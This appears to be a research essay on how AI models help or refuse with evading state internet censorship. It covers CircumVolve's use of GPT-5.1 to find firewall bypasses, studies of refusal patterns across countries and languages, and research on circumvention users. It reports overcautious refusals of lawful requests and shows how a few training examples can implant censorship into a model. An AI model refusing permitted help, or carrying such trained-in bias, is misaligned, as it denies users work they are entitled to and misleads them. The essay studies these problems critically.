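In November 2026 six researchers from two American universities and GFW Report, a group that studies the Great Firewall, presented CircumVolve. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1, an ordinary commercial language model, to look for ways past state filters. Two doctoral students, Ali Zohaib and Jade Sheffey, developed it under the computer scientist Amir Houmansadr, according to UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship* (2026).

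Specialists used to do this work by hand. They studied a block, guessed what triggered it, wrote a program to avoid the trigger and tested it, which often took weeks or months. CircumVolve automates the cycle, as the anoni.net community's *CircumVolve, a study using large language models to search for censorship evasion* (2026) explains:

1. The researchers describe a kind of blocking and how to score an attempt to evade it.
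2. GPT-5.1 writes or rewrites a short program that alters how a connection looks to the filter.
3. The system runs the program and records what happened.
4. GPT-5.1 receives the score, any error messages and a readable record of the traffic, and tries again.

A program scores well only if it gets past the filter and the destination server responds correctly. Without the second condition, the model could score well by deleting the blocked site's name from the request. Houmansadr compares the process to natural selection.

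The team tested programs first against a simulated censor and then on real networks, using servers it had rented in four countries. It found 47 distinct strategies, of which 27 were new as far as the researchers knew. China Digital Times' *GFW Report使用AI突破防火墙，反审查技术迎来新进展* (2026) gives the results by country:

| Country | Strategies that worked |
|---|---|
| China | 34 |
| Iran | 20 |
| Pakistan | 17 |
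| Kazakhstan | 10 |

These numbers add up to more than 47 because some strategies worked in several countries. They can't be used to rank the firewalls by strength, because the team tested each type of internet traffic in only two or three of the countries, depending on what each country blocks.

Faisal (2026), in *$1 of GPT-5.1 Tokens Found New Ways Around China's Great Firewall*, reports that the first bypass of the Chinese system cost less than a dollar. The underlying figure is a median of under $1 in model charges before the first bypass, calculated across successful runs in all the settings tested rather than for the Chinese system alone. It excludes the rented servers, the researchers' time and the unsuccessful runs.

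#### Whether GPT-5.1 ever refused

Neither the anoni.net community nor China Digital Times mentions any refusals, but some may have occurred without stopping the automated search. If the model refuses in one round, the system can send another request, whereas a reporter who gets a refusal may give up.

The costs give a rough indication of how often GPT-5.1 complied. A hundred rounds cost about $10, or ten cents each, so half of the successful runs must have produced their first bypass within about ten rounds. If GPT-5.1 had refused 90% of the time, as the GPT-5.4 models did in *Blind Refusal*, ten rounds would have produced one program on average. That seems too few for a method that depends on repeated revision, so GPT-5.1 probably complied with most requests in those runs. The median would exclude any run that failed because of refusals.

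One OpenAI model wrote circumvention code, while its successors declined nine in ten requests to get round a bad rule. The later models may be stricter, but the requests also differed. In *Blind Refusal*, a person describes a forbidden act and asks for help with it, whereas in CircumVolve, experts set a programming problem and supply test results. A model trained to decline when someone proposes breaking a rule may respond differently to a technical problem, even if the solution would break the same rule. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

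If framing is the cause, models help the people who need help least. An engineer can present the reporter's problem as a question about network traffic, while the reporter is more likely to describe the censor and the newspaper. Ordinary users like the reporter will benefit from CircumVolve only when developers build its strategies into their tools, and the team has begun working with VPN providers on this.

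The system is dual use because a censor could run it to find and close gaps in its own equipment. The researchers acknowledge that publishing their strategies may help censors block them. They published anyway because well-resourced censors could find the same gaps on their own, and because earlier research suggests that censors need time, perhaps months, to deploy new methods. The anoni.net community thinks a censor could copy the tests fairly easily, because they cost little and the code is public. The censor's requests to the model could match the researchers' word for word, so a filter that checked only the requests could not block one without blocking the other.

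### Other work with AI assistance

Commercial models also help circumvention developers with less sensitive tasks. The team behind Lantern, one of the tools described earlier, maintains a library of 533 research papers on censorship and ways round it. When the team's software finds a new paper, Claude proposes labels and extracts the findings, and a person reviews the result. Other AI assistants can then search the library. Claude therefore routinely handles detailed material on evading detection, although summarising a paper is less demanding than writing a tool.

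*CensorAlert* (Zohaib, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by some of CircumVolve's developers, that uses model-based agents to collect reports of censorship from forums, chat groups and social media. The system monitors censorship, so it provides no direct evidence of how models respond to requests for circumvention.

The Human Rights Foundation, a New York nonprofit, reports that activists have built circumvention tools with AI coding assistants. This suggests that people outside university laboratories can also get this help.

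All this evidence comes from people who succeeded. An activist whose assistant refused has no tool to present, and researchers who meet refusals can switch to another model without mentioning it. The projects show that commercial models sometimes help with circumvention, but not how often.

### Complaints about blocked work

Complaints have the opposite bias. In 2026 developers reported that security filters had interrupted their ordinary programming work or moved them to a weaker model, as in the OpenAI forum threads described earlier. These reports are believable, since Anthropic itself says its cyber classifiers can catch benign work, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

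Complaints alone can't establish how often models fail, because the total number of similar requests is unknown. Forty complaints from 400 requests would mean a failure rate of at least 10%, while forty from four million would make the known rate 0.001%. People who get a good answer rarely post about it. Some people who complain may also have misjudged the cause, because a service can switch models for reasons unrelated to security.

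The public record is likely to be even less complete for circumvention requests. A reporter in China who posted a blocked request on a forum would be publishing evidence that they had tried to use a proxy, a risk that a developer in California doesn't face. A lack of complaints would therefore not show that the filters let requests about proxies through.

The forum threads also concern programming and lost access to a chosen model. They don't show how a classifier treats requests about a proxy, a VPN or a privacy setting. The invented base-rate example in the previous section shows how such requests could make up a large share of a filter's flags, but only the companies can say whether they do.

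### The missing test

A better test would send many models the same circumvention requests and change one feature at a time. It could borrow its cases from the five people who want a proxy. A reasonable version would vary

- **the country**: China, Russia, Iran, the Emirates, Britain, or none stated;
- **the language**: English, Russian, Persian, and Chinese in both simplified and traditional characters;
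- **the purpose**: blocked news, a blocked game, an age check, an office filter, fraud, or none stated.

The language of a prompt can affect a model's response independently of location. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, found that responses differed when the same prompts were written in simplified and traditional characters. Their study concerned political speech, so the effect may not carry over to technical requests.

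With 20 wordings of the request, these features give

20 × 6 × 5 × 6 = 3,600 prompts

Each country would have 600 prompts. If the prompts counted as independent and a model helped about half the time, the test could measure the difference between two countries to within about six percentage points. Detecting smaller effects would require more wordings, since 20 versions of one request resemble each other. Repeating each prompt several times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

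The wordings should range from "what is a proxy?" to the full request for a proxy that the network can't recognise. Some should ask an agent to set one up. Others should describe the same server set-up without mentioning a block, to show whether the technology or the evasion triggers the refusal.

#### Separating the model from the classifier

The overall refusal rate can't show which layer is responsible. Let *c* be the share of requests that a classifier blocks and *m* the share of the rest that the model refuses. The user experiences a total refusal rate of

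*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

If the classifier blocks 5% of requests and the model refuses 40% of the rest, 43% are blocked or refused. The total is the same if the classifier blocks 40% and the model refuses 5% of the rest. The company needs to retrain the model in the first case and correct the classifier in the second.

With open models, testers can easily separate the model's effect from the classifier's by running each alone and then both together. With closed services, they would have to record error codes, labels and switches to another model along with the text of each answer. They should also test the developer interface and the consumer app separately. *Dual Standards*, a paper in the 2026 proceedings of FOCI, a workshop on free and open communication on the internet, examines how moderation differs between the two.

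Naming a country in a message is also different from appearing to send it from there. In countries where the service is available, testers could send some requests from rented servers there, as the CircumVolve team did for its own tests. Elsewhere, they could measure only how the model responds to a stated location.

#### Scoring the answers

Sorting answers only into help and refusal would miss too much, because an answer might explain the general idea of a proxy but not how to disguise it, or give instructions that no longer work. Testers could build the proxy from each answer and run it against a simulated censor. This would also detect answers that the AI service had weakened without saying so. Testers should score warnings separately, so that a model gets credit for warning a user in Xinjiang about the danger of detention while still helping.

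The pattern of refusals would then suggest whose idea of harm the service applies:

| If help falls mainly when | the likely explanation is |
|---|---|
| the user is in a country that bans the act | the model follows local law |
| the restriction is narrow and protects children, but not when it is a blanket ban | the model follows something like the human-rights standard |
| the purpose has a victim | the model judges by effects on third parties |
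| the request mentions disguise, whatever the country or purpose | the filter mistakes circumvention for an intrusion |
| the request is in a particular language, wherever the user is | the model has learned a habit from text or training examples in that language |

Real results would probably mix several of these patterns, and a pattern alone can't prove that a company intended it. The company could check by rerunning the prompts with each layer switched off in turn and comparing the results with its labelling instructions.

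## Whether models carry restrictive states' rules abroad

The argument for following local law depends on a censor's rule applying only within the censor's own country. Suppose a woman in Sydney asks an AI service how to set up a proxy for her parents in Shanghai. Australian law allows her to have the answer. If the model refuses because China forbids the connection, it applies the Chinese rule to someone in Australia.

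Nobody has tested that case. Researchers have instead studied political speech, mainly whether models will criticise governments that punish criticism. Only one of their papers reports how models answered a question about getting round a firewall. To show that a model applies a state's rule abroad, a study must find refusals outside that state and then trace them to the rule, and the second step has proved much harder.

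### Protest flyers requested from Australia

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven requests about ten places to ten models, using an Australian address. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to protest, and two concerned violence against the authorities. The Board aimed each request at four targets per place, such as the king or the government in general, and repeated it five times. It collected 13,524 answers.

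The gap between 34% and 14% comes only from the flyers and poems. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places and declined almost every request involving violence (92% for restrictive places, 94% for the others). So they weren't simply avoiding restrictive countries.

The models also differed greatly in how often they refused to write flyers and poems:

| Model | Places that permit criticism | Places that punish it |
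|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini (average) | about 45% | about 66% |

The last row is an estimate. If ten models average 14% and the first eight total 51 percentage points, the remaining two must average (140 − 51) / 2, or about 45%. The same calculation for the restrictive places gives 66%. These two models were cautious about every country, but more cautious about some.

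Three of the ten models show practically no gap. One of them is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro has one of the largest gaps. A Google policy of obeying foreign speech laws would produce that difference only if the company applied it to just one of the two models.

#### How closely the refusals match the laws

Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, although Turkey is one of the countries that punish criticism. It refused all five against Cambodia's king and four of five against Thailand's king. For almost all the requests about the two kings, its reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch. The model evidently connected the request with the law for only some of the countries that have such laws.

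Taiwan fits the theory worst. It permits criticism but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mainly because of the two Claude models. Beijing has no obvious reason to protect Taiwan's president from a protest flyer, so these refusals match neither government's rules. A general tendency to refuse requests that touch on disputes involving China would explain them better.

The reasons models give for refusing do little to explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, stating that it could not target world leaders "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused, and says it cannot determine what causes the gap.

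The Board's study contains no replies from the companies. The Associated Press asked several of them to respond when it covered the study in July, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

#### What this suggests about proxies

A flyer against Xi Jinping and a proxy for Shanghai are both legal to request in Australia and risky in China. Llama 4 Maverick refused the flyer because such material could be "illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China", and a model could give the same reason for refusing the proxy. But the flyer request, unlike the proxy request, names a leader and mentions a protest. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, which suggests that protest itself made them cautious.

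A request for circumvention help also doesn't have to name a country. A student in Britain can ask how to disguise a proxy without giving the model any foreign law to apply. If the Board's finding extends to circumvention, it would mostly affect people like the woman in Sydney, who has to mention China to explain what she needs.

### Whether refusals follow the user, the language or the model

The Board kept the user's location and language fixed, but a larger study varied both. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, compared 15 models using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. The researchers reached eight models online through VPN servers in 12 countries and ran eight on their own computers, with DeepSeek V3 in both groups. They collected more than 700,000 answers.

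The rates below are for "moderation", a much broader category than refusal that also includes evasive answers, false answers and ethical objections. For example, when Gemini told a user who had called gay people a burden that it strongly disagreed, the study counted the answer as moderated.

Location made the least difference overall. Answers to Russian addresses had the highest moderation rate, 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%, but the mix of models probably explains much of the gap. Only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok answered from Russia, because OpenAI and Google did not serve the country. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of all the models (38.4%) and GPT-4.1 the lowest (20.6%). If three models moderate 40%, 30% and 20% of answers everywhere, their average is 30%, but it rises to 35% in a country where the third is missing, even if no model treats users there differently. Moderation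 of political statements was 15% lower than average from Russia, whereas a model applying Russian censorship would moderate them more.

The user's location seemed to affect moderation within single models. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than half the time for users in India, about 35% of the time in Germany and 29% in Brazil. No obvious law would make German politics more sensitive in India than in Germany. The researchers did not repeat each query, and they drew some of the statements at random, so part of the difference may be due to chance. When they told one model, Qwen 2.5, where the user was, its moderation rate did not change significantly.

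**Language** made a bigger difference, but the pattern does not match how strictly countries censor. Zulu had the highest rate, 33.8%, and Portuguese the lowest, 22.4%. South Africa, where people speak Zulu, is one of the freest countries in the study. Russian had slightly less evasion and objection than Portuguese. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models have seen little Zulu text and are cautious when unsure.

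The choice of model mattered most. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 differed by 18 percentage points, and the differences between models were far larger on some subjects. DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4% of the statements about religion in China, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o mini. It moderated 47% of all the China-related statements, compared with 20% for the other online models. A person in Berlin who chooses DeepSeek therefore gets answers about China similar to those a person in Beijing would get.

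This suggests that changing models would help someone seeking a proxy more than appearing to be in another country. The *Blind Refusal* study also found that models differed widely on requests to break rules. But neither study measured how models answer requests about circumvention.

### Four possible causes

A refusal that suits a censor can arise in at least four ways. A company may add a filter outside the model, or it may train the model to comply with a law. The model may have been trained on censored text. Or it may tend to refuse requests that involve named people or sound illegal, whichever country is involved. Only the filter and the deliberate training clearly enforce a state's rule.

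#### A filter outside the model

Chinese chatbots are the clearest example of a state's rules operating abroad. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, another 2026 NDSS paper, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they entered 80 politically sensitive questions on each website, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, which let them distinguish a filter from a trained refusal.

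Some filters rejected a question before the model began to answer. Others intervened after a web search or withdrew an answer the model was already writing. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping and the server sent the whole answer to the browser, but the website showed a content warning instead. The block must therefore have come from outside the model.

The services differed widely even though they all operate under Chinese law. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The law evidently leaves companies considerable discretion over how much to block.

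The researchers also tested the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and the filters worked the same way. Chinese rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so the companies could have limited the filters to users there.

Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's online version moderated 41% of the statements about religion in China, while the version they ran on their own computers moderated about 24%. An extra filter in the online service is a likely explanation. The paper's abstract says that DeepSeek moderates more when it runs locally, but the detailed results show the reverse.

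Filters of this kind can't explain the gap the Oversight Board found. The Board switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters and received no error messages indicating a content block. The cause of those refusals was probably in the models.

#### Compliance trained into the model

These studies report only one result on circumvention, and it also concerns the models. When Ablove and colleagues asked in Chinese how to bypass the Great Firewall, Kimi and Qwen sometimes refused with a stock sentence. The traffic showed that the models had generated it themselves. The researchers call their findings on trained refusals anecdotal and list only eight from Kimi and two from Qwen across all the questions.

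Those refusals may reflect Chinese rules or the same reluctance to help with rule-breaking that American models show. DeepSeek's R1 offers stronger evidence that a company can build a state's restrictions into a model. Anyone can download R1 and run it privately, without a company filter. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored even when run this way, after removing any that three American models treated as unsafe.

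Of the censored answers, 2.7% were refusals and the rest were stock answers favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and said that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 topics, R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 topics.

Censored training text alone is unlikely to produce such uniform results. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the 10,030 questions. The six smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1 censored at most 0.3%. Something in R1's later training probably explains the difference, though outsiders can't see what DeepSeek did or why.

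An experiment in the same paper shows that this takes little training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. Using ten plain refusals raised the rate to 98.5%. The censorship also spread to other subjects connected with China.

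A company could therefore use very few examples to teach a model to refuse requests for help with proxies and other ways around censorship. It could also do so by accident, through one careless entry in a list of criminal activities. The model would then refuse users in Sydney as readily as users in Shanghai. However, none of these studies found evidence that an American company had trained a model to obey another country's speech laws.

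#### Text that censors have already cleaned

A model can also absorb a censor's views without anyone intending it. Companies train models on collections of web pages, and pages from China already omit much of what the state forbids. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public collection that many developers use, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls and found 325 of them.

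To look for effects, the researchers compared models' answers to prompts in two Chinese scripts. People in mainland China mostly use simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. The same sentence can appear in either script with the same grammar and meaning, so poor translation can't explain a difference between the answers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the team asked seven American models to "tell me about" censored keywords, detained dissidents and other sensitive subjects, ten times each, with random nouns as a control.

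The effect was strongest when ChatGPT was asked about the Uyghurs. When the question was in simplified Chinese characters, it described their food, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When the question was in traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

The team also trained a classifier to recognise censored writing, using articles from a Chinese online encyclopedia and from Chinese Wikipedia. For four of the seven models, the classifier labelled significantly more answers as censored in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a difference on the random nouns, so its result may be unrelated to censorship. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled more of the traditional Chinese answers as censored.

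In total, the models refused 7,850 times in simplified characters and 9,835 times in traditional. If they were enforcing Beijing's rules by refusing, the simplified total should have been higher. Most of the difference comes from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the largest category of refusals was sexual content. Censored text seems to have changed what models said about China without making them refuse more.

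Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause, because the companies don't publish their training data and the two scripts are also used in different cultures and have different amounts of text. They conclude that a user's language predicts the bias and location does not, but their evidence doesn't support the claim about location because they did not compare locations.

A later study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, supports the same general explanation. ABC News reports that the researchers found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people generally don't consider it one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

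The likely effect on a proxy request is a slanted answer. China blocks tutorials and publishes warnings, so a model may have seen many official statements in simplified characters that circumvention is illegal. It might tell someone in Vancouver who asks in that script that VPNs are against the law, which is wrong in Canada. But enthusiasts outside China publish detailed guides in the same script, and a model may have learned from those too. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

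#### General caution

Some refusals would probably occur even if no state had a law on the subject, because a model may avoid attacking named people, organising protests or discussing anything that sounds illegal. Claude Opus 4 gave similar reasons for refusing requests for flyers in permissive and restrictive places, including that it couldn't predict how people would use them.

Concern for the user can also make models appear to defer to censors. When models answered the Oversight Board that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, the word "risk" appeared in their reasoning in 133 of 232 cases, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. These answers were opinions, not refusals, and a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what caused its answer. Still, the pattern suggests that the models associated restrictive governments with danger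 to protesters.

Criticizing a restrictive state can be dangerous even from abroad. A Thai student in Brisbane who puts her name to a flyer against the king may face arrest when she goes home. If a model refuses to write the flyer for that reason, Thai law matters only because of the risk to her. The censor benefits whatever the reason for the refusal, because the student doesn't get her flyer. But a company whose model is overprotective can train it to warn people and then help them. That would not satisfy a company that wanted to obey Thai law.

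The proxy for Shanghai raises the same issue. The parents, who would use it, face some risk, and their daughter in Sydney faces little. A protective model would ask who will use the proxy and explain the penalties. Refusing only because she mentioned China would protect nobody, since she could not weigh a risk that the model had not explained.

### Telling safety from censorship

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish refusals that prevent harm from those that suppress a subject. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from posts that Twitter had removed or withheld in five countries, and half adapted questions sensitive in China to six countries, including France and the United States. For each prompt, the team extracted the topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about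 them. They reasoned that a model that refuses even this is refusing because of the topic, since the new question asks for nothing harmful.

Most refusals disappeared. GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original prompts but only 7.0% of the questions about topics. The share that disappeared is

1 − 7.0 / 37.4 ≈ 81%

The figure was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 54% for a model that DeepSeek had derived from R1, and the researchers conclude that the derived model applies censorship. That conclusion is doubtful, because the same model censored just 0.15% of the questions in the *R1dacted* study. The prompts differed, but R1's restrictions on Chinese subjects can hardly be the main reason the derived model refused here. General caution is at least as plausible an explanation.

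The results by country are also unclear. The seven models refused most often on prompts about China or Russia and least often on prompts about France or the United States. Yet Yadav and colleagues conclude that refusals do not differ across countries, apparently because a model that refused often for one country also refused often for the others.

The test has a more basic weakness when applied to circumvention. A model might agree to answer questions about VPNs and the Great Firewall, then decline to explain how to set up a proxy. The test would count that as a safety refusal because the model had agreed to discuss the topic. But the woman in Sydney is asking for practical help, and a state that bans such help is restricting the instructions as well as the topic.

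#### Which kind a circumvention refusal would be

Naseh and colleagues use a different test, comparing models with each other. They call a refusal "global" if R1 and a set of reference models all refuse, and "local" if only R1 does. Refusals to give weapons instructions are global, while refusals to answer questions about Taiwan are local. If Kimi and Qwen refused to explain a proxy and American models explained it, the refusal would be local, and a Chinese rule would be the first explanation to consider.

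If American models refused as well, the scheme would class the refusal as global. The researchers' examples of global refusals include ways of "bypassing security measures designed to protect sensitive information". A refusal to help with a disguised proxy could easily be put in the same category, because the proxy resembles an intruder's tool.

"Global" is also a generous name for agreement among a few companies. The three models that Naseh and colleagues used to remove unsafe questions were o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, all American. They removed a question if any one of the three flagged it. Suppose that each model wrongly flags a harmless proxy request 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

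1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

About half of such requests would then leave the dataset as general safety problems, even if R1 had refused them because of Chinese policy.

The test proposed in the previous section would be a better guide, especially if it also included a request for the same disguised connection to reach an employer's network from a hotel that blocks VPNs. A model that refused this request too would probably be reacting to the disguise rather than to China.

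The little direct evidence available suggests that the refusals by Kimi and Qwen reflect Chinese rules, since GPT-5.1 helped the CircumVolve team get past the same firewall. But that team posed a programming problem rather than a question in Chinese, so the difference may be due to the request rather than the country where the model was made.

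## Who uses circumvention tools, and what harm passes through them

A company that judges the proxy request by its effects has to estimate how many of the people asking mean harm and how much a refusal would hurt the rest. Research on circumvention users allows rough estimates of both, but nearly all of it covers people who already have the tools. People who ask a chatbot for help may be less technical.

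### How many people get round China's controls

The Chinese government doesn't publish figures on circumvention, and outside estimates differ by a factor of ten. Batke and Edelson, in the magazine ChinaFile, found estimates from 2015 and 2018 of about 30% of internet users, and one from 2022 of about 3%. Many such estimates come from small samples or online surveys, and some come with no explanation of the method. China had roughly 721 million internet users in 2016, so 30% would have been 216 million people and 3% 22 million.

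The obvious explanation for the fall is the crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017, though the estimates probably also measure different things. Pressure of this kind can sharply reduce use, as it did with Lantern, which went from more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 to fewer than half a million two years later. But some estimates were far below 30% even before the crackdown. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) cites a 2015 survey in which about 5% of urban residents actively got round the controls, and a 2012 US congressional report that put the rate between 1% and 8%. A survey that counts anyone who has ever used a VPN will get a much higher number than one that counts regular users.

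The evidence on motives is also thin, but it suggests that many users want entertainment. In a 2018 industry analysis, 54% of Chinese VPN users wanted better entertainment. Patrick Boehler, a media researcher, told Batke and Edelson that streaming services and foreign gaming platforms are highly popular. Some customers may not know that they are circumventing anything, because they simply buy a box online, connect it to the Wi-Fi and watch Netflix. Black-market subscriptions start at about $2 a month, which Boehler takes as a sign that the market is large.

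Most people never try to get around censorship. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of respondents didn't know that sites such as Google were blocked. Domestic apps do most of what foreign ones do, and one tool provider told researchers that people "almost never accidentally stumble upon a website that's censored". A user described setting up a family chat on Signal, a blocked messaging app. The mother disapproved of censorship, but she did everything else on WeChat and wasn't motivated to switch.

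Of the five people who might send the proxy request, then, the student with the blocked game is probably more typical than the reporter.

### What Beijing students did with free access

Chen and Yang recorded what people did, because surveys of motives depend on what people will admit. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool and gave about two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to a fast commercial tool that took less than a minute to set up.

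Some of these students received only the tool. Others were also encouraged to read foreign news, first through two months of newsletters about blocked news sites and then through two months of quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

Only 55% of the students who received the tool alone ever activated it. They weren't just ignoring their messages, because 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated that within a week. Of those who activated the tool, 27% did not use it actively, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites. As a share of everyone who got free access, the regular news readers therefore come to at most about

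0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 2%

The active users averaged 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Encryption hid what they looked at there, and some of it may have been political. But their time on foreign sites did not rise when the *Times* carried more stories that Chinese media had suppressed. About 77% of the men in the study and 62% of the women used the tool at least once for pornography, much of which China also blocks.

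Students who got the encouragement kept reading the *Times* after the payments stopped, for an average of 3.4 minutes a week, including those who never switched the tool on. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it. Chen and Yang conclude that demand for uncensored news in China is low but not permanently low. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, because small payments had a large effect while the newsletters alone had little.

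I would put less weight on that last point. The students knew that the tool logged their activity. The researchers take the pornography figures as evidence that the logging did not inhibit them, but students willing to risk embarrassment might still have feared arrest. The participants were also mostly students at an elite university, and they were studied before the crackdown. People with less protection may have had better reasons to stay away.

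If nearly half the students wouldn't spend a minute activating a free, working tool, a single refusal from a chatbot would probably turn away many casual users, though a determined user would look elsewhere.

### When a familiar service disappears

Interest in circumvention can change overnight. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. In a 2018 study, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts compared posts tagged with a location in mainland China before and after the block. The number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% had found a way around the block.

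Many of them must have got a VPN that day. The app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, gained new accounts at more than seven times the usual rate. The new users were less international than earlier Chinese users of Twitter, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes.

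By their second day, the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people get a tool to keep up a habit and also gain access to other blocked content. The evidence has gaps because few people tag their location and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China.

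A health emergency also increased circumvention, without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the weeks around the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020. The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from China rose 1.4-fold at once and later settled about 10% above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, activity doubled and was still double a month later. Chang and colleagues estimate that 320,000 people joined Twitter because of the crisis, assuming that users who don't tag their location behaved like those who do.

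People who came for news of the epidemic also read about censored history and exiled dissidents. Researchers found no such spillover on the German, Italian, Persian and Russian versions of Wikipedia, which readers could open freely.

These findings fit with the Beijing experiment if timing matters. In an ordinary month, few people with a circumvention tool want foreign news, but many do when something disrupts their lives. An AI company that sampled proxy requests in a quiet month would find mostly requests related to games and television, and might conclude that refusing them does little harm. Automated monitoring could also wrongly flag thousands of similar requests about disguised connections as a coordinated attack when they all arrive on the day a government blocks an app.

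### Russia, Iran and Myanmar

Russia is now the largest test of whether people will keep using a service after it is blocked. VPNLab's *VPN usage by country 2026* (2026) reports a survey from early 2025 in which 47.7% of Russian internet users said they had used a VPN, even before the restrictions of 2026. That was the highest share of any country in the survey, and the world average was 23.1%. These figures include both people avoiding censorship and people connecting to an office.

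In 2026 Russia restricted WhatsApp and Telegram. The News International's *Russians turn to VPNs, multiple phones as internet controls deepen* (2026) cites a BBC count of 9.2 million VPN downloads in March. It also describes a Moscow interior designer who uses three devices and two messaging apps, and switches her VPN on and off depending on the task. In June, CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026) reported a market research survey in which only 10% were prepared to give up their VPN.

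Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. SecurityLab's *VPN как коммунальный платёж* (2026) reports that Russians keep several VPN services at once, so one person may account for four downloads. It also reports that they share access keys with relatives, so a single subscription may serve a whole family.

The block still worked on many people. Afterwards, the share of Russians who got news from Telegram channels halved to about a tenth, according to *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), a survey by the independent pollster Levada Center. That resembles the loss on Instagram in China, although the Instagram study counted people posting and Levada Center asked about news. Russians also have a substitute in MAX, a government-backed messenger where about as many now follow the news. Ynet's *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs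 and multiple phones* (2026) links MAX's growth to the outages and restrictions elsewhere. In August, one in five respondents told Levada Center that internet restrictions had made their lives seriously harder.

Circumvention tools stop helping during internet shutdowns like those in Iran. The government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January 2026, then a nationwide blackout of about 88 days from late February. By May, internet providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages, according to VPNLab's summary of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, Freedom House's annual report. Proxies and chatbots on foreign servers both need some connection out of the country, so a chatbot's advice on getting through a shutdown is useful only to people who asked for it before the shutdown began.

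Castro (2026) reports in *'Celebrating this partial restoration is not right'* that digital rights experts expect another blackout. In June, Habibinia (2026) wrote in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that Iranians said Instagram and TikTok remained extremely difficult to open after the connection returned, even with VPNs.

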